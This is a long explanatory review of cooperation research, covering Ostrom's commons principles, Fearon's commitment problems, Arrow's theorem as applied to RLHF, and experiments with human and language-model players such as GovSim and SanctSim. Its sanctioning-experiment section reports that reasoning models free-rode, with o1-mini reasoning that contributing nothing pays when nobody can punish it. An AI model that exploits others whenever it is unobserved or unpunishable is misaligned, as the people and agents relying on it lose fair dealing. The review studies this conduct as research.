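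*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes the kind of case that Levine and colleagues used. An angler is deciding whether to use a new hook on a lake. If only a few people use it, they catch more fish and nobody suffers, but if too many do, the fish population collapses. Suppose the lake can support five people with the hook, and only this angler will use it. If two others would like to use it, all three could do so safely, but if 19 others would, letting them all use it would empty the lake. Someone who asks "what if everybody did that?" would therefore allow the hook in the first case and object in the second, even though the angler does no harm in either. Levine and colleagues found judgments that fit this logic in both adults and children.

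In the public goods game, everybody is better off if all contribute than if all keep their tokens. A player who contributes for this reason does not first check what the others do, unlike someone who only reciprocates. This can get cooperation started, but it also lets free riders exploit her, so a group that relies on it still needs a way to deal with them.

When someone judges an action by asking "What if everybody did that?", the answer also depends on how she describes the action and whom she counts. "What if everybody cheated their partners?" sounds bad, but "What if everybody took points from a machine that has no use for them?" may not, and someone who asks it that way can exploit an AI with a clear conscience. If the machine represents a person, the second description is wrong, and taking the points sounds bad again.

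An AI agent would need to reason about such rules consistently for others to rely on it. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), by the research organisation Centre for Human Progress, reports a study from the same year in which Tennant and colleagues gave four frontier AI models the same moral considerations in different orders. The order should have been irrelevant, but the models changed their judgment in 0–22% of cases. The lower end of that range suggests that the problem is avoidable.

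If order matters, two agents that read the same facts about the lake in different orders could settle on different rules. A negotiator could also arrange its arguments to get the answer it wanted. The result doesn't show how well models apply the universalisation test itself. The order in which people consider moral cases can change their judgments too, so it would be useful to know how often people change their minds when they receive the same considerations as the models.

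## What does political science say about rules, enforcement and consent?

Someone who asks "what if everybody did that?" may hold back from overfishing a lake, but she can't make her neighbours ask the same question. Political scientists study how groups deal with this problem, including who makes and enforces the rules, and why people who lose under a rule should accept it.

### The overfished lake

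Suppose five people fish a lake that can hold up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each person catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. Now suppose one of them catches 20. Only 40 tons remain, so the lake starts the next month with 80, and all five must cut their catch to 6 tons each for a month to refill it. Over the two months, the overfisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, the others get 16 each, and the group catches 10 tons less in total.

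This resembles the public goods game, except that people cooperate by taking less rather than by contributing more. The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest won't necessarily act on it, because each benefits from the result whether or not she helped. Olson expected large groups to fail for this reason unless they could coerce their members or offer something that only contributors receive, such as insurance for union members. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the result to provide it alone.

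The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to shared resources in 1968 and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". That phrase leaves open who should do the coercing. The two classic answers are an outside authority, such as a state that fines overfishers, and the fishers themselves.

An outside authority needs good information. The overfisher gains 6 tons, so a fine above 6 tons would deter her if an inspector always caught her. Now suppose the inspector catches overfishers 80% of the time but also wrongly fines honest fishers 20% of the time. Overfishing then raises the risk of a fine by only 60 percentage points, so the fine must be above 10 tons, and honest fishers lose more than 2 tons a month on average to mistaken fines. If the inspector can't tell overfishers from honest fishers at all, no fine will deter overfishing.

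The fishers can see each other's boats, so they may know more than an inspector. But someone has to spend time watching and risk a quarrel with the overfisher, while everyone benefits from the result. Enforcing the rule is therefore a public good too, and people can free-ride on it.

### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities solve this problem in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight principles for managing shared resources. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), long-lasting communities tended to follow these principles and failing ones tended to violate them. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each principle mainly depends on.

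| Principle | On the lake | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish, and where | Local knowledge |
| Fit with local conditions | The limit suits this lake and its fish | Local knowledge |
| Collective choice | The fishers set the rules they live under | Right to take part |
| Monitoring | Someone who answers to the fishers checks catches and stocks | Both |
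| Graduated sanctions | A first small offence costs less than repeated overfishing | Local knowledge |
| Conflict resolution | Fishers can settle disputes cheaply and nearby | Both |
| Right to organise | The government recognises the fishers' own rules | Right to take part |
| Nested layers | The lake's rules fit into those for the whole river | Both |

A well-informed outsider could supply much of the local knowledge by surveying the fish, learning when they breed, and finding out which families depend on the catch. But she couldn't supply collective choice, because even a perfect rule would not be the fishers' own if she wrote it alone.

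Ostrom's communities don't show which of these matters more, because people who help make a rule also put their knowledge into it. But they are evidence against the idea that only a state can manage shared resources. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users. She also reports that people in experiments overharvest less when they can talk to each other, even though game theory predicts that talk alone will change nothing.

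Some of the principles need reworking for AI agents. A graduated sanction normally gives the offender a chance to learn, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't learn from a warning. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that share a knowledge base. For agents without memory, it uses sanctions mainly to contain harm. The system limits how fast a misbehaving agent can act and alerts its operator, who can fix the agent.

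### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

States have no government above them, so studying them helps show what happens to agreements that nobody can enforce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all, since war destroys lives and resources and there should be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each state on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

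Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why rational states go to war. The first is private information. Each state knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and may gain by exaggerating them. The second is a *commitment problem*, in which at least one state would have reason to break a deal that both prefer to war, so they can't reach it. Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some issues are impossible to divide, since states can usually take turns or compensate each other.

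He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repetition, which can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, doesn't help here, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate in the next round.

States face the same problem if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose whichever state attacks first in the dispute above wins 70% of the time. A surprise attack would then be worth 60 to each, and no division of 100 can give both 60. Fearon doubts this alone has caused wars, since leaders didn't reason in these terms even in July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

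He thinks a second kind of commitment problem, in which one state is growing stronger, is more common. Suppose the land yields 10 a year and both states value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, which makes owning it forever worth 100. War would cost each side 20. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30.
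- If it waits, a later war will be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to it, so the rising state can take all the income from next year on without provoking one. The most that the rising state can offer for peace now is the whole of this year's income, which is 10.

The declining state therefore attacks, and each side can expect 30, whereas each would have had 50 if they had shared the income equally forever. Neither state has misjudged the other's strength or motives. The rising state is willing to promise an equal share today, but both know that it will have reason to demand more next year. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later attack. The rising state can sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of what is making it stronger, such as territory.

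### What software can enforce

Software can solve a commitment problem when every way of breaking the deal goes through that software. Two trading agents could each deposit a payment with a program that releases the money once both have delivered. A system could also prevent the gunslingers' problem by requiring both agents to approve any action that neither can undo, such as deleting shared files. This is a simple way to enforce contracts like those that economists tested on language models.

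Software can also punish rule-breakers. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a design by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues for preventing collusion in markets. One program monitors market signals, and another gradually raises the penalties. No agent has to spend its own money on enforcement, so none can free-ride on the others' efforts. The system is in effect an outside authority, and it needs good information, just as the inspector at the lake does. A program can confirm that a file arrived on time, but it may not be able to tell whether the work in it is good.

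The agents' owners are harder to bind. A company can replace its agent, change its instructions or leave the platform, so an agent's promise means little if its owner can ignore it. For example, a company might agree to share customers with a rival while expecting to have a much better model next year. Like the rising state, it may leave once it no longer needs the rival. A deposit larger than its gain from leaving would solve the problem if the company couldn't get the money back by suing the platform or taking control of it. The deal therefore depends on a court or another enforcer with power over the company. Whoever can rewrite the software has similar power over every agent on the platform, so the other users need some protection from that person too.

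### Language models at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could govern themselves. Their simulation, GovSim, uses the lake described above, along with a pasture and a polluted river that work the same way mathematically. Five copies of a model choose their catches privately each month, see what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The group succeeds if the resource survives for 12 months.

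Each model played each of the three scenarios five times. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month. All of these models are now several generations old, so GovSim's findings about why models failed are more useful today than their scores.

Talking reduced overuse of the resource, as it does among people. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. About half of the messages were negotiation, while excuses and punishment together made up only 1%. The agents had no fines or other sanctions, so a group could only try to persuade a greedy member. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

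Piatti and colleagues also tried the universalisation test that Levine and colleagues had studied in people. They reminded each agent that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. The reminder may have prompted moral reasoning, but it also told the agents the exact amount they could safely take. Models that were better at calculating this limit in separate tests also tended to survive longer, so some groups may have failed at arithmetic rather than at cooperation. Testing a reminder without the number would help to separate these explanations.

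### Paying to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reviews human experiments showing that a chance to punish free riders can make a large difference to cooperation. Fehr and Gächter showed in 2000 that people will sustain cooperation by punishing each other, and Gürerk and colleagues found in 2006 that people voluntarily move to groups that allow punishment.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gürerk's experiment for language models, in software called SanctSim. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group plays its own public goods game with the usual multiplier of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend tokens from a second allowance of 20. Each token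 spent either gives another member 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

Unlike the players in *CoopEval*, these agents were not told to maximise their own points. They couldn't talk, and the software gave them new names every round, so they couldn't build reputations. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

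| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | close to 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
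| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The models in the bottom five rows are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less than the four ordinary models. o1-mini's explanations included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could punish it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically lead to more cooperation.

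The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes free riding, because the ordinary and reasoning models also differ in size and training. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort version had the most free riders and played only one game. Turning reasoning on and off in the same model would be more informative. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

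Even successful models enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.7 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewarding made little difference to a group's total earnings, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round but ended with 37, presumably because punishment destroyed the rest. They would have earned more if none of them had contributed anything.

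Punishment can fail in other ways too. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents play a public goods game with and without a punishment stage. In comparable human experiments, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the agents, contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment, depending on the model's size. At several sizes the agents punished generous members more than stingy ones, although the largest model did the opposite. Teo's draft covers only one older family of models, and the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. The agents may therefore have punished more than was recorded, but that probably wouldn't hide a gain as large as 12 tokens.

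An enforcer can also undermine the group's own efforts. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) mathematically models a population in which some members give up some of their own payoff to punish or reward others. Cooperation was highest when an institution punished only defectors. When it punished only members who punished others, cooperation fell almost to zero, below the level without any institution. The model contains no real people or AI agents, but it suggests that a government that suppresses local enforcement may leave the group worse off than if it had done nothing, which would be a reason for Ostrom's seventh principle.

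### Three voters and a cycle

A group that makes its own rules needs a way to combine its members' views. Social choice theory studies how to do this, and it also matters for training AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies. Developers train a scoring function on these comparisons, then adjust the model to score higher. Suppose three people rank three possible replies to a user who asks whether his novel is any good.

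| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Gentle | Refusal |
| Ben | Gentle | Refusal | Blunt |
| Cleo | Refusal | Blunt | Gentle |

Ana and Cleo prefer blunt to gentle, Ana and Ben prefer gentle to refusal, and Ben and Cleo prefer refusal to blunt. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote in stages, the order decides the winner. Refusal wins if blunt and gentle compete first, but blunt wins if gentle and refusal compete first. A scoring function can't put blunt above gentle, gentle above refusal and refusal above blunt. At best, it can give all three replies the same score, which hides the disagreement.

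In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options and two voters, no rule can turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these four conditions, which *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) lists:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
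- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Giving points by rank avoids cycles but violates independence, because the order of two replies can depend on a third. Suppose three raters rank a blunt reply first, a gentle reply second and a refusal third, while two raters rank the gentle reply first, the refusal second and the blunt reply third. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the gentle reply wins with 7 points, against 6 for the blunt reply and 2 for the refusal. Without the refusal on the list, the blunt reply would win, because three of the five raters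 prefer it to the gentle one.

A standard scoring function has the same property. If developers collect every comparison equally often, the function ranks replies by how many comparisons each one wins, and the totals are again 7, 6 and 2. The model learns to be gentle, but it would have learned to be blunt if the raters had never seen a refusal. This result may be reasonable, because nobody ranks gentle last, but the developers influenced it when they chose which replies to show. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys results of this kind, in which training methods provably violate properties people would want from a fair way to combine judgments.

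Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad or that cycles are common. If the fishers are choosing a catch limit and each prefers limits closer to her own ideal, majority voting produces no cycle, and the middle voter's choice wins. A parliament usually has to pass one law for everybody, but an AI system can be blunt with some users and gentle with others. Developers still need a common rule when an answer to one user affects other people, such as whether to help someone find a stranger's address.

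In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose which people give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. Arrow's theorem applies mainly to combining feedback. It doesn't help developers decide whom to ask, and even a careful voting rule won't help people whose feedback was never collected.

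### Compliance, consent and legitimacy

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. Consent means agreeing to be bound by the rule, with a real chance to refuse. Legitimacy is what gives people bound by a decision a reason to accept it, even when they dislike its content.

Suppose a company sends drones over the lake and automatically fines anyone who catches more than 10 tons. Everyone complies and the lake stays full of fish, but nobody has consented. The company could ask the fishers to sign an agreement and ban anyone who refuses. They would probably all sign, but if they have no other way to make a living, their signatures are weak evidence of consent.

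Now suppose the fishers elect a committee, which hears everyone's views and sets a limit of 9 tons. One fisher voted against it because she thinks 10 is safe. She still has reason to accept the limit, since her vote counted as much as anyone else's and she can appeal or campaign for a change next year. The committee's rule can therefore be legitimate for her without her agreement. The company's rule is harder to defend to a fisher who dislikes it, even though it allows her to catch more.

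Survival and contribution rates measure compliance, so they can't show whether a rule is legitimate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a follow-up to GovSim, counts a run as a success if it lasts to the end and poverty forces nobody out. It records deliberate removals separately, so a group can expel members and still count as successful. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent power over the others and reports both how long the resource survives and how much of it that agent takes. Measuring the agent's share is useful because survival alone doesn't show how the resource is divided.

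There are two arguments for seeking people's consent to a rule, even when everyone complies and the fish survive. The first is that people who accept a rule are more likely to follow it when nobody is watching, which reduces the need for enforcement. In an experiment published in 2010 by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, the same policy increased cooperation more when participants had chosen it by vote than when they had no choice. Better local knowledge can't explain the difference, because the policy was identical. The second argument is that people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, even if the rules would work without it.

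Waiting until people have had a say in a rule can do more harm than imposing it without them. If the fish would be gone before the fishers could agree, an official might be right to impose a limit on catches at once. That is a good argument for a temporary limit, but a much weaker one for leaving the official in charge after the fish recover.

AI agents can bind people to rules they have never seen. An agent that accepts a platform's rules complies with them, but its principal has consented only if she authorised it to make that kind of agreement. The people who rate a chatbot's replies may have consented to do that work, but they can't consent for the millions who will use the chatbot. Those users would have more reason to accept its behaviour if they could find out what rules it follows, challenge them, and help choose the next version, perhaps in discussions that AI helps to run.

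## Why do the disciplines disagree about evidence?

Researchers can agree that a group cooperated and still disagree about what this proves. Some want a simple model that explains the cooperation. Others want evidence that the same agents succeed with strangers, an experiment with paid participants, or a record of how real communities behaved. These preferences affect which results each discipline believes.

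### Explain first or improve first?

Barfuss and colleagues describe such a disagreement between two groups of modellers. Complex systems scientists, who study how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts, as a flock does from birds, want to understand cooperation first and improve it afterwards. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning first try to make agents cooperate better and then work out why their approach worked.

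| | Complex systems science | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
| Scope | Simple environments, where cooperating is one of the available actions | Detailed environments, where agents must learn how to cooperate |
| Criteria | Level of cooperation, and a plausible and simple mechanism | Total welfare, and algorithms that scale up and generalise |
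| Tools | Equations for change over time, mathematical analysis | Algorithm design, simulation |
| Strengths | Results that mathematics can explain, little computing | Varied agents, large environments |

The overfished lake illustrates the difference in scope. A complex systems scientist might give each fisher two options, taking 10 tons or 20, and calculate when restraint spreads. An engineer might give each agent a boat, a net and a view of the nearby water. The engineer's program has no action labelled "cooperate", so the agents have to discover that they benefit from leaving some fish in the lake, and they also have to learn to steer. If the total catch is low, the agents may have been selfish or just bad at fishing. The two-option model avoids this ambiguity, but its conclusions may not hold for fishers who have to find the fish first.

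Complex systems scientists and engineers can each find fault with the other's best work. Complex systems scientists admire tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, because such a simple rule does well against much more complicated ones. An engineer may reply that the rule is no use to an agent that sees only boats moving around and can't tell which of them is defecting. A complex systems scientist can object that engineers' large simulations have so many adjustable settings, and so much randomness, that nobody can tell what produced the cooperation.

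### An equation for learning

Barfuss and colleagues, who include researchers from both fields, propose a bridge. They replace the learning algorithm with an equation for what it does on average:

new probability of an action = old probability × e^(learning rate × learning signal) ÷ total

The learning signal is positive if the action brings more reward than the agent expected, counting both immediate and later rewards, and negative if it brings less. The total is the sum of the same product over all available actions. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

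Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and has a learning rate of 1. The signal is −0.2 for cooperating and +0.2 for defecting. The product is 0.5 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.409, for cooperating and 0.5 × e^(0.2), or about 0.611, for defecting. These add up to 1.020, so the new probability of cooperating is 0.409 ÷ 1.020, or about 0.40. If the signals stayed the same, the probability would fall to 0.31 after a second step and 0.23 after a third. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would lower it only to 0.49.

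In practice, the signals change as the other agents learn, so researchers apply the equation to every agent at once and track how the group's behavior changes. Closely related equations describe evolution, which is why the equation is familiar to both fields. An agent that cooperates half the time corresponds to a population in which half the members cooperate, and learning corresponds to the more successful half becoming more common.

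In the paper's main example, two agents play a public goods game in a world that can collapse. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at every step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points per step until the world recovers, which has a 1% chance at each step. The agents always ended up defecting if they valued the next step at less than about 70% of the present one, and always ended up cooperating if they valued it at more than about 85%. Between these values, the outcome depended on how cooperative they were at the start.

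Whether the agents cooperated also depended on their history. When the researchers slowly increased the agents' patience, the agents switched to cooperation at about 83%. When the researchers then lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until their patience fell to about 70%. So two groups with the same patience and payoffs can behave in opposite ways because one used to be more patient.

These results matter to engineers, who usually judge training by a curve of rewards over time. In one comparison, two learning runs that started almost identically seemed to settle after about 180 steps and hardly changed for another 200 before diverging to very different strategies. An engineer who had stopped at step 300 would have reported a stable result. Barfuss and colleagues suggest measuring how many of the possible starting points lead to cooperation, which is more informative about a group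 than one successful run.

The equation simplifies learning by averaging out chance, as if each agent had unlimited experience or a perfect model of its current surroundings. Real learning algorithms learn from limited, noisy samples, and earlier work by Barfuss and a colleague found that this noise helps agents learn to cooperate. The equation may therefore underestimate cooperation. It also treats each situation separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others that look similar, which can help or hurt. Most studies of this kind cover only two agents, often in a game whose surroundings never change. Barfuss and colleagues think the sudden shifts in their example probably also occur in large simulations, but nobody has worked out when.

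### Paying and deceiving participants

In experiments with people, economists usually pay participants according to their decisions, to see what people do when generosity costs them money. They also avoid deceiving participants, and their journals generally reject experiments that use deception. Participants who expect researchers to lie may stop believing the stated payoffs, and then the experiment no longer tests the intended game. Participants' trust is a public good among researchers, because laboratories often recruit from the same pool and one researcher's lie can spoil another's experiment.

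Psychologists more often permit deception when they can't study a question without it, and they normally tell participants the truth afterwards. They also rely more on hypothetical choices and questionnaires, since much of what they study, such as guilt, has no price.

Deception is especially useful for studying machine partners. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effect of a bot's label from that of its behaviour by giving some participants false information about their partner. A researcher who won't deceive participants needs a machine that plays just like a person, so that only the label differs. Building one is fairly easy for a short game. Von Schenk and colleagues, for example, trained an algorithm to imitate the choices of earlier human players. It is much harder for a game of 50 rounds, where the machine also has to react as a person would.

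But some participants don't believe the deception, as Mutzner and colleagues found in their mixed groups. Someone who suspects that the "AI" is really a person may treat it like one, which would make the measured machine penalty too small. Researchers can exclude the doubters, but suspicious people may differ from others in how readily they cooperate.

### Who gets the machine's money?

Economists are committed to real stakes, but that doesn't settle what they should do with money that a machine wins. *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (March, 2021) reviews more than 160 experiments with computer players. An earlier version, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, covered 90 of them and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally with computer players, and can often exploit these players.

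Von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions from 160 studies in March's review to see how they described the machine's earnings to participants. They found five approaches and compared them in their own experiment. In each round, participants chose between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. The last column shows how often they chose the other one.

| Who receives the machine's earnings, according to the instructions | Studies in the review | Unselfish choices in the experiment |
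|---|---|---|
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| A person not involved in the game | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
| No information | 132 | 14.5% |
| *Human partner, for comparison* | | 29.9% |

The difference between human and machine partners was about 6 percentage points when an uninvolved person received the machine's earnings, and about 21 points when nobody did. Researchers could therefore report a small or large machine penalty from the same game.

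The two numbers also measure different things. A participant who keeps money that would otherwise go to nobody isn't treating anyone unfairly, so the 21-point difference is weak evidence of her attitude to machines. When a person receives the money either way, any remaining difference is better evidence that the machine itself matters. Even then, the participant may be less generous because the machine puts some distance between her and the person who benefits.

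In most studies in the review, participants weren't told who received the machine's money. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 42% of the participants who weren't told said afterwards that nobody received it, and only 4% thought the experimenters kept it. In a separate group that read the same instructions but didn't play, only 18% thought nobody received the money, and 21% thought the experimenters did. The players seem to have preferred to believe that their selfishness harmed nobody.

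Researchers can avoid saying who receives the computer's earnings without breaking the rule against deception, but then they don't know which game people think they are playing. March's conclusion that people are more selfish with computers may be correct for most of these experiments and still exaggerate how selfishly people would treat a machine that works for someone. Many real machines do, but companies often don't make clear who profits from them.

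### Can language models replace human participants?

Some researchers ask language models to answer as people would, because simulated participants don't need to be paid and can't be wronged by a lie. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes several other advantages. Researchers can run an automated survey in a day for a few hundred dollars and simulate an interview for pennies. They can also try millions of interactions under many different conditions, including conversations between political leaders who would never visit a laboratory, and estimate which experiments are worth running with real people.

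The best evidence in favour comes from American survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 of them, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and calculated the effects from its answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. A later version of the study, published in *Nature*, found that the correlation remained high for experiments whose results weren't public when the model's training data ended, so memorisation alone can't explain the model's accuracy.

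A high correlation shows that the model can rank effects, but not that it can measure their size. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real change. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* version that GPT-4's predictions were about twice the real effects overall. This hardly matters to a charity choosing the best of three messages, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether labelling a machine reduces cooperation by 5 points or 10. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's forecasts gave better results than either alone.

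Training language models on human data can help them predict how people will answer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The models' predictions then matched the distribution of human answers more closely, even in studies left out of the training.

A model can come close to human answers and still be wrong about what an intervention will do. Suppose people contribute 8 tokens on average without punishment and 14 with it. A model that predicts 10 and 11 is off by only 2 and 3 tokens, but it implies that punishment adds 1 token instead of 6. A model that predicts 3 and 9 is off by 5 tokens both times but gets the effect exactly right.

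Li and Ji (2026) show that this problem occurs in practice in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They had three language models simulate each of the 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 points for two standard regressions. But the models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about 9 points, twice those of the regressions.

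Choosing the most realistic simulation could make the simulated effects less accurate. Li and Ji showed the models examples of how similar people had answered. This produced the most realistic answers, but for Claude 3 Haiku it raised the error in effects on people's actions from 8 points to 44. The effects were most accurate when Li and Ji instead prompted the models to reason from a psychological theory of environmental behaviour. A researcher judging only by the realism of the answers wouldn't reliably have chosen that prompt.

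Beliefs and actions were also more closely linked in the models' answers than in real people's. The correlation between climate beliefs and climate action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers with the basic prompt. This is a serious problem for research on cooperation, because participants often approve of contributing but then keep their tokens.

The comparison with regressions is somewhat unfair to the models, because fitting the regressions required human results. The three models were also small and are no longer current. Newer ones may predict effects better, but researchers can't tell from how realistic their answers look. The two studies are compatible, since Hewitt and colleagues looked at survey answers, while Li and Ji found the largest errors in actions. Experiments on cooperation mostly measure actions, so Li and Ji's study is the better guide to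 them.

### The missing minority

A model that predicts the average well may still leave out much of the variety among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison across several games, including the Trust Game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. On average, a randomly chosen answer from a language model was more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer.

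A model can achieve this result by ignoring unusual people, so it isn't necessarily a success. Suppose 60% of people split a sum of money equally and 40% keep it all. If we pick people at random and ask what share of the population chose as they did, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A model that always splits the money equally scores 60%. It appears more human than real people because it leaves out everyone who keeps the money.

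People who differ from the average can decide whether a group cooperates. One free rider may lead others to stop contributing, and one person willing to punish may prevent this. Von Schenk and colleagues sorted their participants into three types. About 41% disliked having more than their partner and returned kindness, 31% wanted to be ahead, and 28% were mildly altruistic or selfish. A simulation in which everyone behaved like the average of these types would describe hardly anyone.

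Models can also be too well informed to simulate people accurately. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes another test, in which researchers asked models to predict how people would answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. In one case, the model predicted that most people would get all ten right. A group simulated this way might never include a player who free-rides because she misunderstood the rules.

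The evidence from social dilemmas is discouraging so far. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in single-round Prisoner's Dilemma games, compared with 37% for people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* cites a 2024 study in which language models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person.

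Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that all models are too generous, because the reasoning models in the sanctioning experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues often contributed much less than people do. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes another test, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, in which GPT-4o-mini behaved most morally and a large Qwen model least. The choice of model can therefore determine the result. The same problem affects tests such as Concordia, which use artificial characters to represent human partners. An agent may do well with overly generous characters and then do badly with people.

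A more promising approach, which *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) recommends, is to combine simulated and real participants instead of replacing people. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and predicts that a machine label lowers contributions by 8 tokens. The researcher also runs the experiment with 400 real people from the same population and has the model predict their choices. If the model overestimates the drop by 3 tokens for these 400 people, she can subtract 3 from 8 and report a drop of 5. This correction removes the model's systematic error. The estimate is also more precise than one from the 400 people alone, but only if the model predicts individual choices well.

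Simulations can also reveal mistakes before an experiment begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to improve the design of experiments with human participants. If simulated participants misread a question, the researcher can rewrite it, which does little harm even if people would have understood the original.

None of these objections applies when researchers study how language models themselves behave, as in *CoopEval*, because the models are then the real subjects. The objections do apply when someone uses the same results to draw conclusions about people.

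### One finding, five standards of proof

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played with either a human or an AI, and concludes that people are less inclined to cooperate with an AI. Many later experiments found something similar. Whether these results establish that people cooperate less with machines depends on what the reader wants to know.

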